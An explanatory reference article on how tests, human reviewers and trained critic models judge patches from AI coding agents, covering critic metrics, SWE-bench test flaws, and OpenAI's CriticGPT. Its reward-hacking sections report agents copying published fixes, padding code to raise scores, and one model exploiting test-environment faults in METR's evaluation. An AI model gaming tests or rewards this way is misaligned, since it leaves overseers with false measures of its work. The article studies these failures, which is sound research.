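# Learned critics and reward models as judges of code written by AI agents

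## How code can be judged by tests, by people and by trained models

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits its files and runs commands to complete a programming task. The set of changes it proposes for one task is called a patch. Someone or something must decide whether a patch is good enough to join the project's shared code. For decades, other programmers made that decision with the help of automated tests. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, traces formal code review to a 1976 paper on code inspection at IBM, and reports that developers at large organisations spend ten to fifteen percent of their working hours on their colleagues' code. Agents now produce changes faster than people can read them, so software teams have begun to hand part of the judging to learned critics. A learned critic is any trained model that judges code, or the record of an agent's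 work on it, with a score or in words.

That leaves three kinds of judge: tests, people and critics. The question is whether any one of them may decide alone.

### One patch from request to merge

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a made-up security repair in which a login system lets users in when the password field is empty, and an agent must fix it. Suppose a developer gives this task to Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent. GitHub documents the steps that follow.

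The agent works on a branch, a separate line of the code, and can push changes only to that branch. It reads the login code, edits it and runs commands. All its messages, actions and tool outputs form its trajectory. Before the agent finishes, a static analyser searches the new code for known patterns of vulnerability without running it, and other scans look for leaked passwords and unsafe dependencies. A review agent, which is a learned critic, also reads the proposed change and comments on it. The coding agent then tries to fix any problems these checks find. The result is a draft pull request, a patch submitted for review. By default, the project's automated workflows, which usually include the tests, do not start until a person with write access approves the run. A person must then review and merge the patch, and the developer who requested it cannot approve it.

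Tests can be used wherever there is code to run. In Anthropic's example, two tests must pass, one with an empty password and one with no password. A critic can be used earlier and more often, to judge a half-finished trajectory, several finished attempts side by side, or the pull request. Human review mostly happens at the end, and may not happen at all. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of public repositories where many agent-written pull requests got no human review, and where the people who did take part often steered the agent instead of inspecting its code independently.

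### What each judge can observe

Tests are best suited to judging whether code behaves correctly, because they run it. If a test logs in with an empty password, the patch is faulty, unless the test itself is wrong. A pass is weaker evidence, because it covers only the inputs somebody thought to try and the tests may be flawed. Even SWE-bench, a standard collection of real repair tasks from public Python projects, contains flawed tests. A critic or human reviewer who only reads the patch has to predict what the code would do when run, and people are not especially good at this. Monperrus cites a study of code reviews at Microsoft which concluded that they rarely catch deep logical bugs and are mainly useful for sharing knowledge and making code easier to maintain.

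Tests are less reliable for judging security, because attackers choose the inputs that ordinary tests leave out. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) collected 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks on security tasks and confirmed 170 cases where the patch passed its functional checks but was still insecure. In one task, the code built a shell command from outside input. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place, and the patch passed because the tests used only harmless inputs. All the runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so the rate is a poor guide to current agents, but the tests would have the same gap for any model.

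One can write separate security tests, and *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) built a benchmark around them because SWE-bench evaluates functionality alone. Their verdicts are lopsided, though. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) puts it as a bound: a failed security test guarantees a vulnerability, while a passed one leaves every untried attack open. This matters more as scores rise. In *PatchBench* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent with the GPT-5.6 Sol model passes 97.3% of the tasks in an existing set of 300 vulnerability repairs, and the paper treats the figure with suspicion. Each task supplies a single working attack, so a patch may do no more than suppress that one crash, and the agent may have memorised the public fix. A critic or a person can at least notice an unsafe call without having to trigger it. Whether they do is another matter: language models in reviewer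 roles let through the cases that Bai and colleagues confirmed. (That is partly selection, since a flaw that a reviewer caught and the agent then fixed would not be among the 170.)

When code is merged, a reader can only guess at its maintainability, which is how easily others can change it later. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured it afterwards in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They assembled 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. They ran each later task twice with the same agent and the same hidden tests, once on top of the original developers' earlier changes and once on top of the agent's own. The share of tasks that agents solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes than when they built on the developers'.

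The disadvantage of starting from agent-built code seems to come mostly from tests the code already fails, rather than from code that is hard to build on. Two-thirds of the agent-built starting points already failed tests from earlier tasks. Where the inherited code passed all of them, and the next task was not already solved, the disadvantage disappeared (a difference of +2.7 points, with a 95% interval from -0.5 to +6.1). Rerunning old tests therefore catches more of the trouble than one might expect, at least when the changes are small (the median developer patch in the set touched 17 lines) and the next maintainer is also an agent. The experiment does not measure how easily a human programmer could work with the same code three years later, and for that a reviewer's opinion is still about the best evidence available.

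Code can also be judged by how well it fits the request. An agent may repair the login and also rewrite session code that nobody mentioned, and the tests may still pass. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examines 6,724 patches that solved their tasks, looking for unnecessary changes like these. Of these patches, 2,943 changed more than one unit of code, so there was something one could try to remove. Tests are poorly suited to finding such changes because they can run code that the task didn't require. A critic can compare the patch with the wording of the request. The person who made the request can judge the fit better, since much of what they want was never written down, though even they may not be able to say what is missing until they see a wrong result.

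*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, centres on the argument that every judge of code is a stand-in for human intent. Tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to game, but they check only a small part of what people want. Model judges also take few resources and cover more, but stronger agents learn to exploit them. Expert review covers the most and is the hardest to exploit, but it is in short supply.

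### The four uses of a critic

People put critics to four uses, and the same mistake costs something different in each.

The lowest-risk use of a critic is choosing among attempts. In best-of-K selection, the agent tries a task K times and the system keeps the attempt with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a critic that scores everything too high does no harm. If a faulty attempt outranks a good one, the system may discard the good one, or waste one check if somebody still tests the winner. *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), from OpenHands, the makers of an open-source coding agent, describes a variant that accepts the first attempt whose score clears a threshold. This saves runs, but it makes the level of the score matter as well as the order.

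A critic can also supply the reward in training. The agent produces attempts, the critic scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. A critic whose score trains an agent or picks among its attempts is called a reward model. During training, the critic's errors affect more than one patch, because the agent learns from them. Accepting wrong code seems to be a worse error than rejecting correct code. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) tested this in a simple form of training, in which a model learns from its own solutions after a filter has removed the bad ones. Discarding three-quarters of the correct solutions changed later performance by 0.03 percentage points, which is too small to be a measurable effect. Replacing a quarter of the correct solutions with wrong ones lowered it by 2.57 points. Correct solutions to the same problem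 are largely interchangeable, so losing some does little harm. I would not generalize this to all training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), on learning from noisy rewards, reports that its experiments do not establish that false acceptances are intrinsically more harmful.

When a critic comments for a person, a missed bug leaves the reader little worse off, as long as they don't read the code less carefully because the critic found nothing. A false alarm takes up attention, and after enough of them people stop reading the comments. A critic for daily use therefore has different requirements from one for training, as OpenAI found with the reviewer in its Codex product. If an agent acts on the comments, a false alarm can do direct damage. *Adversarial Review* (2026) gives an example from astropy, a Python library for astronomy. An agent working alone added the requested option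 in 24 lines and passed the hidden tests. In the version with a reviewer, the reviewer raised the case of a user calling a certain function separately. The agent wrote code for that case, removed a stable variable in the process, and failed the tests.

The last use is deciding whether a change may merge. A false rejection only delays the change, since the author can appeal to a human, but a false acceptance lets faulty code reach users because nobody reviews the change after the critic. GitHub already sells this use. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that approval from the company's review agent can count toward the approvals a project requires. The feature is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain file paths, and new commits cancel an approval.

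### Precision, recall, AUC and calibration

Suppose a critic looks at 100 patches, of which 60 are correct. It accepts 50, and 40 of those are correct. Its precision, the share of accepted patches that are correct, is 40 out of 50, or 0.80. Its recall, the share of correct patches that it accepts, is 40 out of 60, or 0.67. Here the positive call is "good patch". For a review agent it is usually "bug found", so precision is the share of reported bugs that are real, and recall is the share of real bugs that the agent reports.

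In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a critic on agent trajectories and tried it on 43,445 new ones with known test results. For successful trajectories, its precision was 0.82 and its recall was 0.85. For failed ones, its recall was 0.64, so it accepted 5,278 of 14,704 failures. Before this training, the same model had flagged just 51 of them. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many failures a critic accepts. About 66% of the trajectories were successes, so a rule that accepts everything would have an accuracy of 66%, the same as the critic's halfway through its training.

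AUC is the probability that a critic scores a random good patch above a random bad one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two good patches score 0.9 and 0.4 and two bad ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the good patch scores higher in three of the four good-bad pairs, and the AUC is 0.75. The result depends on which pairs are counted. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.79 for a critic on a version of SWE-bench when all tasks are pooled, and 0.75 when only attempts at the same task are compared. The pooled figure is higher because scores run higher on easy tasks. Best-of-K selection depends on the within-task comparison because it chooses among attempts at the same task.

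Calibration is how closely scores match the frequency of success. If 100 patches each get a score of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. If only 60 are, the critic is overconfident. Halving every score from a well-calibrated critic would make the scores too low but would not change the AUC.

*E-valuator* (2025) uses a toy case to show that good calibration guarantees less than it seems to. In another example, 900 of 1,000 patches score 0.1 and 90 of those are correct, while the other 100 score 0.3 and 30 of those are correct. The scores are perfectly calibrated. A team that rejects every patch scoring 0.1 loses 90 of the 120 correct patches, though it might think it was risking only a tenth of them.

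### Why the share of correct patches matters

If a critic accepts 90% of correct patches and 20% of faulty ones, the proportion of accepted patches that are faulty depends on how many of the patches it judges are faulty.

| Among 1,000 patches | Correct and accepted | Faulty and accepted | Faulty share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 correct | 630 | 60 | 60 / 690, about 9% |
| 300 correct | 270 | 140 | 140 / 410, about 34% |

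The critic is the same in both rows. If a share *p* of patches is correct, and the critic accepts correct patches at rate *t* and faulty ones at rate *f*, its precision is *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Hu and Chong's critic had a precision of 0.82 on a set where two-thirds of the trajectories were successes. With the same error rates and only 30% successes, about half of what it accepted would be faulty. Precision measured on easy tasks therefore does not carry over to hard ones, where people most want the help.

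The same formula limits how much extra attempts can help. Iyengar shows that if a system picks at random among the accepted attempts, its success rate rises toward the critic's precision but no higher. In the 300-correct case, with tasks of equal difficulty, ten attempts include at least one correct patch 97% of the time, but the system submits a correct one only about 66% of the time, and a thousand attempts would not noticeably improve that. If the system submits the top-scoring attempt instead, the limit is the critic's precision among its very highest scores, which may be better or worse.

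### Reward hacking

The patches discussed so far were produced without regard to the critic, but training pushes an agent toward whatever scores well. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high score without doing the intended task. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the phone maker Xiaomi's report on its models of that name, describes a common form in which the agent finds the published fix for a bug and builds its patch from that. The patch passes the tests, but the agent has learned to look up fixes instead of working them out.

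No cheating is needed for the score and the quality to part ways. The attempts with the highest scores include some that are very good and some that the critic happens to overrate. The harder one selects on the score, the more one selects for the overrating. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect on ordinary text tasks. Human verdicts are expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for the truth, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and optimised against the imitations. True quality first rose and then fell. For best-of-K selection it followed the curve

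*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Quality peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Going from 10 attempts to 1,000 only about doubles *d*, so picking among a handful is fairly gentle pressure.

The fall in true reward is surprising because, if the critic's errors were well-behaved random noise, a higher score would still mean higher quality on average, though by less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues conclude that some other kind of error is needed to explain their curves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimisation" only for cases where raising the score strictly lowers the true reward.

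Agents can also learn to pass tests by taking shortcuts. The Qwen team trained a coding agent on test results, with and without a monitor that penalised shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. Without the monitor, 40.22% of attempts on three versions of SWE-bench passed cleanly and another 28.57% passed using a shortcut the monitor detects. With it, the figures were 60.53% and 0.56%. The agent trained without the monitor therefore had the higher total pass rate, 69% against 61%, despite fewer clean passes. The same monitor was used to count shortcuts, so any it cannot recognise would be counted as clean passes. In the team's work on web pages, where critics read the code, agents learned to write longer and longer code because it raised the score.

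### Whether one judge may decide alone

Monperrus thinks an agent's approval is enough for routine changes. He argues that human approval of agent-written code becomes a rubber stamp because the code looks right, the tests pass, and nobody can spare the effort for real scrutiny. He would keep human review for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable. His position paper reports no new experiment, and he concedes that a critic from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code may share its blind spots. His main remedy for missed defects is to require several independent agents to agree.

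Independent judges are hard to find. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted as correct by at least six of eight model judges, and a majority vote among judges that share errors can lower precision. GitLab, another code-hosting company, advises using a separate model for review, or at least a session with no access to the author's reasoning. It also advises matching the depth of review to the risk of the change.

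To keep the faulty share of merged code to 5% in the base-rate example, where 300 of 1,000 patches are correct, a sole judge could accept no more than about 2% of the faulty patches. The critic in the example accepts 20%, and Hu and Chong's critic accepts 36%.

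## SWE-bench: what a passing test does and does not show

Hu and Chong counted their critic's mistakes by comparing its verdicts with test results, a common method that gives a wrong count when the tests are wrong. Many test results used this way come from SWE-bench or its variants, so the quality of those tests matters to nearly everyone who trains or measures a critic of code.

### From an issue to a grade

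Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench from about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and changed the project's tests, since a change to the tests suggests the programmer had written one for the fix. They then ran those tests on the code before and after the fix, and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

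For each task, the agent gets the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. The grader applies the agent's patch and runs two sets of tests: those that failed before the original fix and passed after it, and those that passed both before and after (a median of 51 per task). A task counts as solved if the patch passes every test, and an agent's score is the percentage of tasks it solves. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96%.

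One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation from source code. The issue reports that Sphinx formats the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting is on. A model edited the right function but wrote the change as though the setting were always on, a mistake that a hurried reader could easily have missed. The patch failed because one of the hidden tests generates documentation with the setting off.

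Two variants have largely replaced the original SWE-bench. OpenAI released the first, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair. SWE-bench Pro is newer and harder, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Its reference fixes average 107 lines across four files.

### Tests that reject correct code

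Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix. An agent that solves the same problem in a different way may fail them.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 Verified tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a specific implementation detail. One such task was to make pylint, a code checker, read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so an agent that picks another name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior missing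 from the description. One pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked for review, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked tasks that o3, a strong model, kept failing, and unfair tests are concentrated among such tasks. It found 82 flawed tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share is higher if any of the tasks that o3 solved reliably have similar flaws.

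Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, examined all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They gave two language models the description and tests of each task and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as too strict only if both models rated it so. On tasks that earlier audits and results had classified, this method found 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of Verified. One flagged task is to stop a date field in Django, a web framework, from crashing when somebody submits an enormous year. The code passes the test only if it returns exactly the text "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions.

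Aggarwal and Hu then had a language model loosen the tests of the flagged tasks, and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them. Of these, 61% now passed, which raised the scores of the top 30 agents by up to 12 percentage points. Some of the newly accepted patches are probably wrong, because when the researchers made the same model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failing patches also passed.

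Overly strict tests also favor models that remember the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce original fixes or exact problem details for some Verified tasks. One Django task requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. While solving it, GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, so a pass on a task like this is better evidence of memory than of skill.

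OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of those tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

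"Broken" here includes tasks whose tests are too easy to pass. The engineers named low test coverage more often than any other fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' figure was 4.1%. About another 23 to 25% of the tasks have other faults, mostly ones that can make a correct solution fail. A commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separately audited the full set and judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, so the two audits roughly agree.

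Agents pass many of the broken tasks. The best pass rate on Pro had reached 80.3% by the time of the audit. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten of those points came from broken tasks, either because the tests were easy or because the agent guessed or remembered what the tests required.

### Tests that accept wrong code

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu ran each project's full test suite on three agents' passing patches from SWE-bench Verified. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed. Newly generated tests then compared each patch with the human fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently.

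Different behaviour is not always wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 certainly incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong. One of the incorrect patches was for a SymPy bug in which creating a point under a certain setting raised an error about imaginary coordinates even when there were none. The agent's patch switched off the check under that setting, so points that did have imaginary coordinates no longer raised an error either.

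Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a higher figure in *SWE-ABS*. They had language models write faulty patches that would pass the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the passing patches by the top 30 agents (2,184 of 11,041). The leading score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and all 30 agents changed rank.

New tests can also be too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that Yu and colleagues, when checking their work before the main evaluation, found 53 tasks whose added tests were tied to the behaviour of the original fix. They revised or removed those tests, but their leading example is still debatable. The task is to change how Django passes a password to PostgreSQL, and 25 patches failed the new test because they didn't convert a non-text password, such as an integer, to text. The issue, as Yu and colleagues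 summarise it, doesn't mention such passwords. Some of the 19.8% may be acceptable code.

### Code that passes and that maintainers refuse

Jimenez and colleagues warned in 2023 that tests alone are not enough, because generated code is often less thorough, efficient or readable than code written by people. The best measurement of how much this matters comes from *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Four active maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI. Two of them maintain scikit-learn, one Sphinx and one pytest. The patches addressed 95 issues from Verified and came from five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers did not know which patches were by AI. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason.

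Maintainers also disagree with one another, so a refusal does not necessarily mean the patch is bad. To account for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. On average, the merge rate was about 35 percentage points below the test pass rate before this adjustment and about 24 points below it after. METR concludes that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

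The adjustment assumes that a reviewer's mood or taste counts against human and AI patches equally. If the maintainers recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects, the adjustment is too small.

METR sorted maintainers' main reasons for rejecting patches into poor code quality (such as verbose code or code that ignores the project's standards), damage to other code, and failure to fix the issue. The mix varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches past the tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more patches that did not work. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was a good deal weaker than Anthropic's models. Better tests could catch patches that don't work or that break other code, but they would do little about quality. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists unnecessary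 complexity, duplicated logic and fragile assumptions among the faults a functionally correct patch may contain.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. METR does not claim that the models could not have done better. However, it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they might not do in practice. The gap may also differ for the models of late 2026, which METR did not study.

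METR also checked whether the tests reject valid patches. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for just one issue. This seems hard to reconcile with Aggarwal and Hu's 61%, but METR did not choose these patches at random, and with only 27 issues the true rate could be nearly one in five. Maintainers also require more than working code, so they may have other grounds for refusing a patch that the tests wrongly rejected.

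### Passing without doing the task

All these errors can occur when the agent is honestly trying to solve the task. Reward hacking causes more false passes, as it did when the Qwen team trained an agent without a monitor. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied existing solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

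How cheating is counted can greatly change a measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR detected more cheating, meaning exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. If cheating attempts count as failures, METR's usual rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the longest tasks then have no data.

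METR calls none of these figures robust. It adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate depends partly on the test. The 11.3-hour figure also depends on METR having recognised the cheating. A pass looks the same whether or not the agent cheated, so another judge has to examine the trajectory.

### How far the flaws weaken other results

Suppose an infallible critic judged a typical top agent's patches for the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and a researcher scored the critic against the original tests. About 373 of the patches would pass those tests and 127 would fail, based on Aggarwal and Hu's figures. The critic would disagree with the tests wherever they were wrong, and this table estimates how often that would happen. The lower estimates apply Wang and colleagues' 11% to the passing patches and METR's one in 27 to the failing ones. The higher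 estimates take the results of Yu and colleagues and of Aggarwal and Hu at face value.

| | Lower estimates | Higher estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Passing patches that are wrong | 41 | 74 |
| Failing patches that are correct | 5 | 44 |
| Agreement between the critic and the tests | 91% | 76% |

This estimate is rough, since the studies used different agents and the higher estimates probably overstate both errors. Still, a critic that agrees with the tests 80% of the time could be quite poor or nearly perfect. Agreement close to 100% would be suspicious, because the critic would have to reproduce the tests' mistakes. A critic trained on test results may learn to reproduce some of them.

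Comparisons between systems are more reliable than individual scores because every system faces the same tests, but weak tests can still distort them. The stronger tests lowered the scores of the four leading agents in Yu and colleagues' ranking by 12.0 to 16.6 points, so the original tests had inflated some agents' scores more than others'. A lead of two or three points on Verified is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better, though a lead of fifteen points is stronger evidence.

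In best-of-K selection, a task that no attempt can pass makes the benefit of choosing look smaller, but it affects all critics equally. Weak tests do more harm, because a critic that ranks a correct patch above a faulty one gets no credit if both pass.

*One to More, More to One* (2026) drops 113 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks, all with published evidence of a specific flaw, and reports results on the other 618. If OpenAI's 30% figure is right, about 219 tasks are broken, so a good number of them probably remain.

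Test results are still very informative. In METR's study, almost none of the patches that failed were fit to merge, compared with about half of those that passed. Tests also catch mistakes that a reader could miss, like the one in Sphinx. They are a good first filter, but someone still has to work out which passing patches are fit to merge. Researchers hope that critics can do some of this work, either by judging patches without running them, as Agentic Rubrics and R4P do, or alongside tests, as SWE-RM does in training. A critic that has learned only to predict test results will not help much, because all of these patches passed.

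## CriticGPT: a critic trained to help human reviewers

A critic can also learn from bugs that people deliberately put into code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT this way at OpenAI. The experiment shaped the company's later work on code review, although Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, judged the critic itself unsuitable for deployment. CriticGPT belonged to the GPT-4 family, which newer models have long surpassed, so its scores matter less today than its method.

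OpenAI built CriticGPT to point out mistakes to the contractors who compare ChatGPT's answers, rather than to guard a codebase. The company trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns the contractors' preferences and supplies the reward. If a contractor overlooks a bug, the training rewards buggy code, and mistakes get harder to see as the answers improve. OpenAI had already tried using a critic on text. Its *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critiques.

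### From an inserted bug to a trained critic

The process starts with a request to ChatGPT and the Python code it wrote in reply. A contractor edits the code to introduce a subtle bug. In one of the paper's examples, the contractor takes a function that should return *n* separate empty lists and replaces `[[] for _ in range(n)]` with `[[]] * n`. The new code creates a single inner list and refers to it *n* times, so adding an item to one list adds it to all of them. The bug is easy to miss because the new code looks like a shorter way to write the same thing. The contractor then describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code.

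To keep the bugs from being too easy to find, contractors tried each one on an existing critic, at first ChatGPT and later an early CriticGPT. Their instructions were to check that the critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this requirement, but it still made the bugs noticeably subtler. The paper's token counts imply that contractors altered about 7,300 answers.

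The same contractor then compares four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one that is the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rates each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it identifies the inserted bug, whether it leaves out any other serious problem, whether it contains a nitpick or invented problem, and how good it is overall.

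A reward model then learns to predict the overall rankings. It scores critiques, whereas the other reward models in this reference score code or trajectories. Finally, PPO, a standard algorithm, trains the critic to write critiques that this reward model scores highly.

CriticGPT and the ChatGPT of the time started from the same partly trained model, but ChatGPT then got more training. McAleese and colleagues also trained a version of ChatGPT with data and computing power closer to CriticGPT's, and CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than that version on ChatGPT's own mistakes. The improvement therefore seems to come from the critique data.

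### Why inserted bugs give firmer ground truth

A contractor who has just inserted a bug knows what is wrong with the code and only has to check whether a critique describes it. If OpenAI had instead asked contractors which critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code they preferred, they would have had to decide whether obscure claims about unfamiliar libraries were true, and notice any serious bug that all the critiques missed. Style also affects people's preferences, so they might have chosen a well-written critique that was wrong. And many ordinary answers have no serious bug, which makes them less useful for teaching a critic to find one.

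Contractors rated critiques more consistently when they had a known bug to refer to. They agreed more about whether a critique had caught the inserted bug than about whether it was thorough or had invented a problem. When they compared critiques of poorly rated ChatGPT code with no known bug, they often disagreed about which was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both inserted bugs and ChatGPT's own mistakes, though GPT-4 graded that test instead of people.

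The contractor can check whether the critic found the inserted bug, but has to judge unaided whether any other problem in the critique is real. Trębacz, who worked on CriticGPT, said in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that even very experienced engineers find it hard to tell whether a review comment on someone else's code is correct. She had more than once dismissed a comment on her own code and discovered only after an hour of digging that it was right. Counts of invented problems are therefore less reliable than counts of missed bugs.

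OpenAI's inserted bugs were also more severe on average than the mistakes models make by themselves, and harder for people to find. Training on inserted bugs made the critic better at finding them, but it also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare in that training data.

McAleese and colleagues suggested training a model to insert more natural bugs. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) does much the same by training a model on real bug fixes in reverse, so that it learns to turn correct code into faulty code. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) instead ask a coding agent to add a feature and collect the cases where it accidentally breaks existing tests. They find that these bugs look more like the ones in human edits than deliberately inserted bugs do. They used the bugs to train coding agents, but a critic could learn from them too. It would still need other examples,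 since existing tests already catch every bug collected this way.

OpenAI also checked whether the altered code contained an obvious giveaway by training classifiers to tell it from unaltered code. The small classifiers struggled, so there was probably no simple clue. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critic still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Asking a model to explain what is wrong may therefore reveal bugs that asking for a single score would not.

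### Trading missed bugs against invented ones

After training, a larger share of CriticGPT's claims were true, but it could overlook problems that ordinary ChatGPT reported. OpenAI added a search method, Force Sampling Beam Search, to produce longer critiques without adding many false claims.

Each critique consists of passages quoted from the code, with a comment on each. The search works as follows:

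1. It inserts the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to choose a passage and comment on it. The critic does this four times, producing four drafts.
2. The reward model scores the drafts, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The search forces another quotation at the end of each of the two and samples four continuations of each, giving eight new drafts. It again keeps the best two, and repeats this until it has done four rounds in all.
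4. From all 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 drafts, it returns the one with the highest value of

*r* + *wh*,

where *r* is the reward model's score, *h* is the number of highlighted passages and *w* is a weight that the user sets.

Suppose one draft highlights two passages and has a reward of 1.0, while another highlights five and has a reward of 0.4. If *w* is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, and the search returns the shorter draft. If *w* is 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, and it returns the longer one. A longer critique is more likely to mention a real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. The reward term limits this, because a long critique still needs a fairly high reward to be selected.

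OpenAI tried four weights, which gave averages of two to five highlighted passages, and used the weight that averaged four for most of its results. It does not know which weight would be best for training ChatGPT. To find out, it would have to collect human ratings and train a separate model for each weight, which it considered too expensive.

One published CriticGPT critique contains both a real bug and an exaggerated warning. ChatGPT had written a function that should open files only inside the directory `/safedir`, and the code checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT pointed out that a user could get around the check with a similarly named directory, such as `/safedir-old`. It also warned that opening the file in read mode could create vulnerabilities, but the function only needs to read files.

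The forced quotations push the critic to report a problem even when the code is fine. Both of OpenAI's main test sets contain only code with a known bug, so they do not measure how often the critic would raise false alarms on correct code. A team whose patches are mostly correct would need to know that rate before using such a critic.

### CriticGPT against paid reviewers

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each item. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%. Contractors then compared the human and model critiques without knowing the source of each, and no one rated their own critiques.

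The raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of code with inserted bugs to the human ones more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of these bugs than the contractors did.

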